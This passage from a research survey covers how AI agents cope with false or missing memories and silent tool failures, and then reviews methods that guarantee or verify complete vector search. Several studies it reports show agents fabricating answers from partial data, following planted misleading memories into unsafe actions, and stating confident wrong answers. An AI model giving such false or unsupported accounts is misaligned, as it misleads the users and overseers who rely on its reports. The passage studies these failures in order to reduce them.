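When an agent searches its memory before suggesting a dessert, it might get back an incorrect entry, such as "User's sister is allergic to nuts", or five entries that don't mention an allergy. The agent can notice the first failure by doubting the entry it reads, but to notice the second, it has to suspect that its memory holds a relevant entry the search didn't return.

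Most experiments on whether agents notice wrong or incomplete recall use other tools, such as web APIs (services that a program queries over the internet), or document collections. Fewer use an agent's own memory, and none of the experiments below deliberately made an approximate index miss an entry.

### Failures without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how agents react when a tool goes wrong. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and the test software interfered with one tool call per run. Three kinds of interference (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. In the fourth, the call seemed to succeed but returned a wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model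 then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong result. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked properly. The rates were almost identical for the three kinds of error message, although these call for different responses, so the agents seem to react to the presence of a message more than to its content. A search that misses an entry produces no message and resembles a list with an item missing.

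The 58.8% figure is probably too optimistic for memory. Some of the wrong results conflicted with something else in the task, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, but nothing in a request for a dessert conflicts with a false entry about who has the allergy.

Extra reasoning didn't help agents notice problems. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before answering to versions of the same models that don't. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they completed tasks about equally well. Kraishan also instructed one pair of models to check every result, and the rate of noticing wrong results went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

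These were older or smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. But newer models also fail when a wrong result looks normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, using an API that silently mishandled those conditions. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 70.2%. The API returned only a number, so an agent could have found the fault only by sending further queries.

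### When a returned memory is false

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm one false record in an agent's memory can do in *StateWise*. They gave a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol 150 tasks, along with stored records about the project, such as whether a branch of the code is protected from being overwritten. The right response was to act in 125 of the tasks and to stop in the other 25.

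With correct records, the agent responded correctly and safely in 80.7% of all tasks. When the team changed one relevant record and kept everything else the same, the figure fell to 38.7%. On the tasks that required action, it fell from 76.8% to 27.2%, and the share of all tasks with an unsafe action rose from 0% to 42.7%. Almost all of the decline came from the tasks that required action, since the percentages imply that the agent still stopped correctly in 24 of the 25 other tasks.

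The experiment measures harm and does not test whether the agent notices false records, though the agent could have looked up many of these facts before acting. The team's own system, StateWise, does check them. Before an action with side effects, it removes or changes each relevant record in turn and has the model plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record, so the system checks it with a read-only lookup or by asking the developer. It then corrects the store and plans once more. With the same false records, the agent was correct in 93.3% of tasks and took no unsafe actions. A lookup can show whether a branch is protected, but the system would have to ask the user who has the allergy.

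Agents sometimes seem to keep relying on old information after something in the session has contradicted it. Peng and colleagues found 40 apparent cases in 100 real coding sessions. A model first picked out 60 candidates, and a check of the cited passages ruled out 20.

If the evidence is gone, noticing becomes much harder. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, built an agent that writes verified facts into a small working memory. It can then clear its conversation and continue from those notes alone. The team altered notes by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded:

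- **Just after the agent had written its plan:** the agent followed the altered plan, because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it.
- **Several steps after the agent had established a fact:** the agent often caught the change, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation.
- **After the agent had cleared its conversation:** the agent never recovered from a change to an earlier fact.

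These observations come from a few runs and don't include rates. But long-term memory is like the third case, since by June the conversation from March is no longer in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact so that the agent can recheck it. In a vector store, each extracted entry could link to the original conversation. This would let the agent catch a mistake made in extraction, such as the wrong family member, but not a false claim already in the source.

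#### Following bad advice

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied what agents do with a wrong memory over a whole task. Five models did web-browsing tasks with short advice in the prompt, written as a memory of past experience. Some of the advice was plausible but wrong for the task. On 77 tasks chosen because memory had previously affected their outcome, the models' first action followed the wrong advice 63% to 72% of the time.

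Weak and strong models followed wrong advice at similar rates, but the strong models' success rates fell more. On the tasks where it followed the advice, the larger Qwen3.5 model succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without memory. The smallest Gemma model's success rate fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. In the two Qwen models, only 7% to 15% of the runs diverted by wrong advice returned to the path the agent took without memory.

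The team also built 231 longer tasks. In one group, the web page displayed a correction, and the memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Success rates fell by 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Moving the memory from the system prompt to the end of each page the agent read barely changed the harm.

One remedy is to put a warning before every memory telling the agent to verify it before acting. With the larger Qwen model on the 231 tasks, wrong advice lowered success by 21.2 points and good advice raised it by 30.7. The warning reduced the harm by 17.2 points and the benefit by 11.0. If these effects hold in general, the warning raises average success only when more than 39% of the memories are wrong (11.0 / (11.0 + 17.2) = 0.39). In the HaluMem tests, at most 62% of extracted entries were accurate, so some stores may be close to that threshold, although a wrong detail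 usually does less harm than advice written to mislead.

Chen and colleagues got better results when the agent first tried the task without memory and used good advice only if it failed. On the built tasks, this did as well as always giving the agent good advice, and on the 77 others it did better, 50.6% to 41.6%. It only works if the agent can tell that it failed and can safely try again, and an action like sending an email can't be safely repeated.

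#### Misleading evidence and missing evidence

Models may be much better at recognising that evidence is missing than that it is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models on documents, asking the same questions with different sets of passages. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage held the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

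Setiawan also compared each answer with what the model said when it saw no passages, and had it abstain if the two differed. This cut the answers to misleading passages to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers. The method wouldn't work for personal memory, because a model has no independent knowledge of facts such as a user's allergies.

### When a needed memory is missing

If a search returns nothing about allergies, the user may never have mentioned one, the system may have failed to store it, its embedding may have ranked too low to be returned, or the index may have missed it. In all four cases the agent receives k entries about something else, so it can't tell from the results which one happened.

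Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast semantic search with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page. Without a cut-off, a semantic search returns its k best matches even if the answer isn't in the store. A developer can add a cut-off that drops weak matches, so that the search sometimes returns a short or empty list. But any of the four reasons could produce such a list, so the agent still couldn't tell them apart.

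Other tools also return wrong or incomplete results without warning. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs and found at least one such fault in 11 of them. Six of the 14 APIs they could test with oversized requests returned fewer records than requested, with no error. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date. Ten ignored a filter if its name was slightly wrong and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large.

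#### Partial results are worse than none

The best evidence on how agents handle incomplete results comes from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford's *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). They gave four agents tasks with real files and databases and a local web server, and made tool calls fail in various ways. In one experiment on 27 tasks, they changed only what the failing call returned. The last three columns show how the runs ended.

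| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Each task had another route to the data, so agents could still get the right answer. They got it least often after a partial result, when they were also about twice as likely to state something false as after a refusal. In one run, a file read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

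A vector search that misses an entry is closest to the first row of the table, since the entries it returns are real. But a truncated table may show its length, and a sum over half of it is wrong, whereas a memory search is meant to return only a few entries and the missing one often doesn't matter.

Agents seldom questioned partial or garbled results. In 91% of such runs, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall share of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the share stayed at about 40% on truncated data. Having a second model monitor the agent lowered the overall share to 10.8%, and the share on truncated data from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor stepped in only after an error message, so it took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

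Reasoning did help here, since false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared ordinary models with versions that reason at greater length, while Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning altogether.

#### Answering without enough evidence

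Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 open models to reply that a question was unanswerable if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

This is not directly comparable with Setiawan's 3%. Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, while many of the document sets in the other study kept part of the evidence, such as a passage that names a film's director but not the one that gives the director's date of birth. Partial evidence seems to be harder to recognise as insufficient than no evidence, as in the experiment with truncated data.

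Chen, Hua and Xiao propose checking the evidence before the model answers. Their scorer, RINSE, adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads all the passages treats them as sufficient. In tests on pairs of document sets, one sufficient and one not, RINSE gave the sufficient set the higher score in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading commercial model, asked directly whether the evidence was enough, scored 78.4%. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

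One of the six datasets is especially relevant to personal memory because it consists of invented news, so a model can't know the answers from training. RINSE scored 77.3% on it, while methods that judge the evidence by reading the model's answer scored 50% to 52%. But nobody has tested RINSE on an agent's memory, and a developer would have to choose a score below which the agent searches again.

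Checks of whether the recalled evidence is sufficient can also miss a failed recall when the request doesn't show what information it needs. "What am I allergic to?" calls for the user's allergies, but a request for a dessert doesn't mention them. A model can answer the dessert request completely from general knowledge, so the check would probably pass, and the agent could suggest a dessert with almonds to a user who is allergic to them.

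#### Confident errors from a memory system

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) recorded whether agent memory systems that gave a wrong answer stated something specific or said they didn't know. The test used six invented users with nine weeks of chats and emails, and collected 972 answers per system. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers for every system, so the differences come from what each system put in the prompt.

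| System | Errors | Specific wrong answers | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate system (a knowledge graph plus a written summary) | 132 | 124 | 93.9% | 12.8% |
| Vector store | 263 | 165 | 62.7% | 17.0% |

The most accurate system gave the fewest specific wrong answers overall, but almost none of its errors were "I don't know" responses, compared with 98 of the vector store's errors. One possible reason is that a better memory system fills the prompt with relevant entries even when the needed one is absent, and the model treats them as sufficient evidence.

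When a judge from another model family regraded the answers, the contrast in the shares of errors held, at 85.4% and 62.5%, but the difference in the last column did not. This second judge was stricter, and by its grading all four memory systems gave a specific wrong answer to about 23% to 24% of the questions. These errors include facts that the system recorded wrongly as well as facts it never retrieved, so the figures don't isolate how agents handle missing entries.

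### Knowing what the store holds before searching

An agent could tell a failed search from an empty store if it had a list of what the store contains. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested a summary that lists attribute names, such as "hiking preference", without their values. It also gives the number of records that are current, replaced by a newer value, cancelled or expired. One example store had 377 current records, 197 replaced, 1 cancelled and 49 expired.

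The main question was whether a model can tell from this summary, before searching, that the store holds an outdated or cancelled record that would make its answer wrong. For example, if a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it, an agent that retrieves the plan but not the cancellation will prepare for a hike that isn't happening.

#### The three-version test

The wording of a question can give away the answer, so Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the same store. For a question about what to expect on the user's next trip to the Brazilian Carnival, the trip is going ahead in the first version, the user has cancelled it in the second, and the store has no record of it in the third. A model read the question and the summary and estimated how likely the store was to hold outdated content about the subject.

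The score is the chance that a version with such content gets a higher estimate than a version without it. Guessing scores 0.50, as does any method that reads only the question. For comparison, a simple name lookup used as its estimate the highest cosine similarity between the question and any name on the list of outdated attributes. The table shows two forms of the summary. The first names the replaced attributes but only counts the cancelled and expired records, and the second names all three kinds.

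| Reader | Only replaced attributes named | All outdated attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name lookup, no language model | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The facts a summary names matter about as much as the model that reads it. On questions about replaced facts, which both forms name, the lookup scored 0.92 and the three strongest models scored 0.93 to 0.94. The strong models lead in the first column because they can use the counts. If the number of cancelled trips goes from zero to one, they infer that the trip in question may be cancelled, whereas the two smaller models can't use that change. But a count doesn't identify the cancelled trip, so two stores with different cancellations can have identical summaries.

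The lists in this test were short, averaging 2.6 names. When the researchers padded the list of replaced attributes to 60 names, the lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Luna's and Sol's scores fell by only 0.06 to 0.07, so a language model is more useful for long lists.

#### What real memory systems write down

The summaries in the table came from accurate records of what had happened to each fact. Real memory systems record this badly. FR-Bank, a system that labels each entry's status, marked 5,968 entries as outdated when only about 102 were. After 72% of the changes, it still had an outdated claim marked as current. Mem0 overwrites the old text with the new, so the interface that the researchers tested showed only that an entry had been updated.

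On a larger set of 661 questions, replacing the accurate summary with one built from FR-Bank's own labels lowered every score. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.82 to 0.71, and the name lookup's from 0.75 to 0.59.

The list of names can also improve the search. In 104 of the 661 questions, an outdated or cancelled record should have affected the answer. An ordinary search for five results found that record for 54 of them. Also fetching the outdated records whose attribute name matched the question raised this to 85 and added about half a line to the prompt per question. Keeping only the newest record for each attribute found none of the 26 cancellations, because a cancellation isn't the newest record of the attribute it cancels.

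Mullick and Tüzün also tested whether a reader could tell whether the store covers a question at all, which an agent must do to notice that an allergy is missing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.88 for Mem0 and 0.90 for A-MEM when the summaries included correct names, and about 0.1 lower when they contained only what each system can express.

If the list includes "food allergies" and a search finds nothing about allergies, the agent can conclude that the search failed. A list that is always in the prompt might also help the model connect the dessert with "food allergies" itself, much as it did when Li and colleagues put a whole file about the user in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested either idea with index misses. The list would also omit any fact that the system never wrote down.

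The study used 40 invented users, and its three-version test had only 30 questions about cancelled records and 30 about expired ones. None of the tested systems maintains such a summary itself. The study also didn't measure whether better judgements about the store lead to better answers.

### Consistency checks and permission to give no answer

The clearest evidence on what helps comes from tools. Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, sends extra queries to test whether an API's answers are consistent with one another. For a count with several conditions, it uses this identity:

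N(F) + N(F without its last condition, and with that condition negated) = N(F without its last condition)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. The counts for "liver and female" and "liver and not female" should be 30 and 90, which add up to the 120 for "liver". If the API ignores the condition on sex, all three queries return 120, and the first two counts add up to 240 instead. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, because the test on sex wouldn't detect an API that ignored "liver".

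The table shows what happened with seven open models when the program that runs the agent's tool calls used the result of this check in different ways.

| What the program does after a failed check | Wrong answers with silent faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
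| Withholds the value | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

The warnings seldom stopped the agents from answering, but they lowered the agents' average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Most models still gave a number until the prompt explicitly allowed them not to.

Allowing the same answer in the prompt without including the check did not help, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Other remedies that left the model to find the problem itself had similar error rates, including a checklist (72.3%) and a second model that reviewed each call (73.8%).

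Dip and colleagues asked another model to judge each result, so that they could measure the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. Without the extra queries, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether the judge only advised the agent or could block the result. With them, 71.2% were still wrong when the judge only advised, but 6.1% were wrong when it could block. When the agent was free to report a flagged number, it did so in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

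SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, it answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. It can't detect a fault if the checks still pass. On types of fault it wasn't designed for, withholding values lowered wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. In a test with nine real APIs, where the team had changed one filter name in the documentation, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%.

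#### What carries over to vector search

Checks on filters carry over almost directly, because an entry either has the right user label or doesn't. The program can confirm that every returned entry belongs to the user and that none appears twice. It can also reject a filter name that the database doesn't define. It can test whether the database applies the filter at all by repeating a search with an invented user's label, which should return nothing. These checks would catch some of the filter bugs that Xie and colleagues found in vector databases, including ones that show one user's memories to another.

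The program can also count a user's entries with an ordinary, exact database query. If she has 40 entries and the search asks for 50, the search should return all 40. This check detects lists that are too short, but not full lists of the wrong entries, which the fast filtered search in Kim and Choe's tests often returned.

A version of the count identity works for ranked results. If two groups A and B together contain all of a user's entries, then

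top k of everything = top k of (top k of A, plus top k of B)

Suppose k is 3 and a search of all her entries returns three with cosines of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.41. A second search, limited to entries from the first half of the year, returns an entry at 0.58 that wasn't in the first list. It should have ranked second, so the first search missed it.

An approximate index will often fail this test even when it is working properly. At a recall@10 of 0.95, about 40% of searches miss at least one of the ten nearest entries if the misses are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Withholding the results each time, as SilentGuard does with counts, would often prevent the agent from using its memory. Merging the two lists makes more sense, since the second search has already found the missing entry. A search that passes the test may still be incomplete, because both searches may have missed the same entry.

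None of these checks can find an embedding miss. If the allergy entry isn't close to the question, every search will leave it out. A sufficiency score or a list of attribute names might show that something is missing, but not why. The program could then repeat the query with exact search over the user's own entries, which takes little time for one person's store. If exact search finds the entry, the index caused the miss. If it returns the same list, the agent can reword the query, search for the attribute by name or ask the user.

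Allowing a model to give no answer probably helps with memories too, although the evidence comes from counts. An agent that finds no allergy entry shouldn't conclude that the user has no allergies. It can say it has no record of any and ask whether there is anything she can't eat. Given Dip and colleagues' results, a developer shouldn't expect a model to do this reliably unless the prompt allows it and the program tells the model when a search may have failed.

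## Ways to guarantee or verify that a search is complete

A program can warn the model that a search may be incomplete only if it can detect this. The simplest way to prevent index misses is to compare the query with every entry.

### When exact search is fast enough

Published timings of exact search differ widely because the programs and the vectors differ. In *WorldDB*, Ganesan (2026) timed exact search of 10,000 entries in an agent memory engine at 4.59 milliseconds, compared with 0.35 for HNSW. At 100,000 entries, the 95th-percentile times were 102 milliseconds for exact search and 1.07 for HNSW, even though those vectors had only 16 dimensions. Faiss, a well-optimised library, is much faster. In tests by Loh and Lee, it took 8.6 to 88 milliseconds on one processor thread to search about a million vectors of 96 to 1,024 dimensions.

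A store that holds one person's memories rarely needs an approximate index. At 88 milliseconds per million entries, an exact search takes about 0.4 milliseconds for 5,000 entries and about 9 milliseconds for 100,000. A language model usually takes seconds to write its answer, so the user wouldn't notice either delay.

Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam (2026), in *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI*, describe CALMem, which uses exact search for up to about 100,000 chunks of conversation. They estimate that this covers months to years of daily use. Exact search avoids the missed entries and start-up delay of a graph index. With 384 numbers per chunk, the embeddings for 100,000 chunks take up about 154 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

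CALMem can still leave out a memory the user needs. It returns five chunks by default and drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.4. If an allergy entry has a similarity of 0.35 to a dessert request, CALMem drops it. This is an embedding miss, which exact search does not prevent.

Searching a large shared store takes longer. Faiss took 165 to 771 milliseconds for about ten million vectors and around a second for 100 million.

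### A guarantee for each query

Loh and Lee's own system, PQR-Search, is for stores of this size. The user chooses a target recall τ and a failure probability δ, and the system guarantees that for every query q

Pr[recall(q) < τ] ≤ δ

With τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, each query has at least a 99% chance of getting all k true neighbours. The probability comes from a random rotation that the system draws when it builds the index, so an unusual query gets the same guarantee as a common one.

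The method works like this:

1. The builder groups entries into clusters of about 1,000, as IVF does. It takes the difference between each embedding and its cluster's centre, applies the random rotation and stores the sign of each resulting number as one bit. It keeps the original embeddings too.
2. A search computes exact distances to the entries in the two clusters nearest to the query. The k-th smallest of these distances is the radius r. At least k entries are that close, so every true neighbour lies within r.
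3. The search then checks the entries in all the other clusters. It discards an entry only if simple geometry rules it out or its bits show that it almost certainly lies outside r.
4. It computes exact distances to the remaining entries and returns the k nearest. If it finds closer entries along the way, it can shrink r.

The search covers every cluster, so it can reach every entry. It still takes little compute. The bits of a 768-number embedding take up 96 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the embedding itself, and the search often reads only the first 16 or 32 bytes. It typically computed exact distances for only about 0.17% of the store.

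#### How the error bound works

Suppose that an entry is at distance x from its cluster's centre and the query is at distance Φ from the same centre. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two as seen from the centre. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between entry and query is x² + Φ² − 2xΦρ. The entry is therefore within r exactly when ρ is at least

θ = (x² + Φ² − r²) / (2xΦ)

The stored bits give an estimate ρ̂ of ρ, and its error is

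ρ̂ − ρ = √(1 − ρ²) · κ · ζ

The builder computes κ for each entry in advance. Because the rotation is random, ζ has a known, nearly normal distribution for any data and query. The search discards an entry only if ρ̂ + κε < θ, where ε is a safety margin. A true neighbour can fail this test only if ζ falls below −ε, and the exact distribution of ζ gives the ε that makes the probability of this equal to any chosen β.

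For example, if x, Φ and r are all 1, then θ is 0.5. For a 768-dimensional embedding, κ is about 0.027, so with ε at 3.1 the margin is about 0.027 × 3.1 = 0.084. The search discards an entry with an estimate of 0.30, because 0.30 + 0.084 = 0.384 is below 0.5. It keeps an entry with an estimate of 0.45, because 0.45 + 0.084 = 0.534 is above 0.5, and computes its exact distance.

A result is incomplete only if the search discards one of the k true neighbours, so the probability of an incomplete result is at most kβ. For k = 10 and δ = 0.01, β can be 0.001, which corresponds to an ε of 3.1. The bound does not need to cover the other entries, because discarding them does not make the result incomplete. If it had to cover all ten million entries in a store, ε would be about 6 and far more entries would survive the test.

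If τ is 0.9 and k is 10, the search can miss one neighbour and still meet the target. The expected number of misses is at most 10β, so by Markov's inequality the probability of two or more is at most 5β. Setting β to 0.002 keeps that probability at or below 0.01.

The system also has a mode that needs less computation but guarantees only that each query's expected recall is at least τ, which shrinks the margin from about 3.1 to 1.65. Loh and Lee suggest this mode for RAG, where one passage can often replace another. The difference matters more for a memory store that holds a fact only once. At τ = 0.9, the expected-recall mode permits up to a 10% chance of missing the allergy entry even if it is the best match, compared with 0.1% for the exact mode with k = 10 and δ = 0.01.

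#### Speed and misses compared with ordinary indexes

On stores of about ten million vectors, the exact mode took 9 to 36 milliseconds per query on one thread, in many cases roughly a twentieth of the time Faiss needed for a full scan.

The table compares it with ordinary indexes that Loh and Lee tuned to an average recall of 0.99. Each cell gives the time per query on one thread and the share of queries for which the search missed at least one of the ten true neighbours.

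| Data | PQR-Search, exact mode | HNSW | IVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 0.8 million | 1.27 ms, 0.0% | 0.11 ms, 17.7% | 4.76 ms, 7.4% |
| Paper abstracts, 1.3 million | 1.49 ms, 0.1% | 0.15 ms, 18.2% | 4.50 ms, 6.7% |
| MS MARCO passages, 8.8 million | 8.86 ms, 0.0% | 0.22 ms, 9.9% | 25.36 ms, 7.8% |
| LAION images searched by text, 1 million | 3.57 ms, 0.1% | 9.60 ms, 9.8% | 31.88 ms, 1.1% |
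| SSNPP image descriptors, 1 million | 2.00 ms, 0.0% | 13.31 ms, 49.9% | 22.23 ms, 0.0% |

HNSW never reached the target average on SSNPP, even at its most compute-intensive setting. On the three text datasets it was much faster than PQR-Search, but 10% to 18% of its results were incomplete, partly because Loh and Lee tuned it for those datasets on stored texts, which turned out to be easier than the test queries. When they tuned HNSW on the test queries, it was still more than five times as fast as PQR-Search on the news articles and abstracts, and about 6% of its results were incomplete.

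A developer could also tune HNSW so that at most 1% of queries fall below a recall of 0.99. In Loh and Lee's tests, HNSW met this target in only 10 of 18 settings, and in those it was slightly slower than PQR-Search. On two datasets of 100 million vectors, however, HNSW was almost five times as fast. So HNSW is usually the better choice if good average recall is enough, and PQR-Search becomes competitive when nearly every search has to be complete.

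The guarantee still holds when the store changes. An insertion adds one new code, a deletion marks one bit, and the developer doesn't have to retune anything. Ordinary indexes became less reliable as their contents changed. Loh and Lee tuned them on half of a dataset, then five times added new vectors and deleted the oldest ones, a tenth at a time. The share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 11.1% to 16.7% for HNSW and from 13.5% to 22.3% for IVF. The guarantee also holds when a search is filtered, because the search can treat entries that fail the filter as deleted. It therefore applies to a search of one user's entries, even if they are a small share of the store.

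#### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that queries and updates don't depend on the rotation. Someone who learns the rotation can choose queries that always fail, so the operator has to keep it secret.

Agent memory can break this assumption without an attacker. Mem0, for instance, searches the store before deciding what to update, so its updates depend on search results, which depend on the rotation. Loh and Lee suggest a smaller δ for such systems. Lowering it from one in 100 to one in 100 million made single-threaded searches take 2.25 times as long on average, which seems a reasonable slowdown.

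A query that fails will keep failing until the system draws a new rotation. The system can do this whenever it merges recent changes into the main index, but it must then encode every entry again.

The search isn't guaranteed to be fast either, because Loh and Lee aim to beat a full scan on real data, not in the worst case. On the SSNPP dataset, where the true neighbours are hardly closer to the query than other entries, it computed exact distances for up to 21% of the store. When retrieving the 100 nearest entries from SSNPP, it was only 3.3 times as fast as a full scan with Faiss.

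### Targets for most queries

Other methods keep the ordinary graph and adjust how long each search runs. They are faster, and they promise less.

*Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* presents a method that sets ef_search for each query. The search descends to the bottom layer as usual and records the query's distances to a limited number of nodes there. From these distances and some stored statistics, the method estimates how the query's similarities to the whole store are distributed. It then looks up the ef_search that queries like this one needed to reach the desired recall. The method cut search time by up to a factor of four compared with earlier adaptive methods, but it meets the recall target only approximately, with no bound on how many queries fall short.

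In *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners*, Li, Shetiya and colleagues (2026) present CTR, a method that checks each result before returning it. CTR runs a normal HNSW search, and a trained rule then accepts the result or sends the query to a second search. No true neighbour can be further from the query than D, the distance to the k-th best result so far. The second search therefore treats the query as a temporary node linked to some of the entries already measured, and follows links until the path length exceeds t′ × D, where the factor t′ allows for detours in the graph.

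In the five-entry graph from earlier, the search with ef_search set to 2 returned B, at distance 2.24, and never reached T. It did compute the distance to C, which is 3 from the query and 2 from T. The path from the query through C to T has length 5, so the second search finds T if t′ is at least 5 / 2.24, or about 2.23.

HNSW has no general limit on the length of its detours, so CTR estimates t′ from one sample of queries and tests the whole procedure on another. If the test fails, every rejected query gets an exact search. CTR guarantees, at a stated confidence level, that at least a chosen share of queries reach the target recall, provided future queries resemble the test sample. If that share is 95%, the other 5% could all come from the same few users.

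Loh and Lee's experiments show how much that last condition matters. They ran a version of CTR that limits the average shortfall in recall. When they left its calibration unchanged and tested it only on the queries furthest from their neighbours, the average shortfall on two image datasets was 1.8 to 4.6 times the limit.

Filters make it even harder to choose a search length. In *VADER* (Chatzakis, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the number of vectors a search had to examine to reach a recall of 0.9 varied up to 30-fold among filters that each passed 1% of entries, depending on whether the passing entries lay near the query or far from it. Like DARTH, on which it builds, VADER stops the search when a small model predicts that recall has reached the target. Training penalises overestimates of recall more heavily than equal underestimates, so the search is more likely to run too long than to stop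 too early. On average, searches ended within 4% of the ideal stopping point. But a stopping rule can't find entries that the underlying search would never have reached, and the fast filtered searches in Kim and Choe's tests missed most neighbours when few entries passed the filter.

| Method | What it promises | Which queries it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | All k true neighbours | Every query |
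| PQR-Search | Recall of at least τ, with probability at least 1 − δ | Every query chosen without knowledge of the rotation |
| PQR-Search, cheaper mode | Expected recall of at least τ | Every query chosen without knowledge of the rotation |
| CTR | Recall of at least τ for a set share of queries | Queries like those in the test sample |
| Adaptive ef_search | Recall near τ, no guarantee | None individually |
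| VADER | Predicted recall of at least τ, no guarantee | None individually |

### Proof that the agreed search took place

All of these methods depend on the database operator running the search honestly. An agent whose memory is held by an outside provider sees only a list of results. The provider could shorten the search to save money, use an old copy of the store or favour some entries.

With V3DB, a client can challenge a result. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, describe the procedure:

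1. The provider builds the index and publishes a commitment, a short code computed from all its contents. Changing any entry would change the code.
2. It answers queries as usual.
3. If a client disputes an answer, the provider produces a cryptographic proof that the list is exactly what the published search method returns on the committed index. The proof reveals nothing else about the index.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment.

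V3DB proves an inverted-file (IVF) search over compressed vectors, because a proof of exact search would have to encode a comparison with every vector, which Qiu and colleagues consider impractical. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. Producing one took 0.8 seconds for an index with room for 8,192 vectors. For a broader search of an index with room for 65,536 longer vectors, it took 24 seconds and 447 gibibytes of memory.

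In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) do the same for HNSW. They found no short certificate for an HNSW result, so their proof covers the complete walk, including every visited node and comparison. Generating the proof took 0.8 seconds for a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. Each proof is 16.5 kilobytes, and a client can check it in 40 milliseconds. A plain HNSW search of the same million vectors takes well under a millisecond, so it makes sense to prove only disputed or especially important lookups.

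VIDA assumes a different arrangement, in which a data owner builds and signs the index and a cloud company runs it. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured the obvious approach, in which the cloud sends every vector the search visited and the client repeats the search. This took 77.6 megabytes per query with 3,072 numbers per embedding. VIDA instead sends short commitments to the vectors and one combined proof of the distances, which cut transfer time by up to 99.2%. A simpler solution might work for one person's memory. Embeddings of that length for 5,000 entries take up about 61 megabytes, so the client could download them once, check them against the owner's signature and run exact searches itself.

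TrustANN, described in Al-Mamun's *Failure-Resilient and Verifiable Distributed Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Retrieval* (2026), relies on agreement between copies instead of a proof. It keeps several copies of each part of the store on separate machines and accepts a result only if enough copies, in independent locations, return similar lists. Otherwise it marks the result "unverified", which an agent could act on. Requiring two of three copies to agree reduced the tested attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. The check added 9.4% to the 95th-percentile search time, and it fails if an attacker controls half or more of the copies of any part.

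#### What a valid proof leaves open

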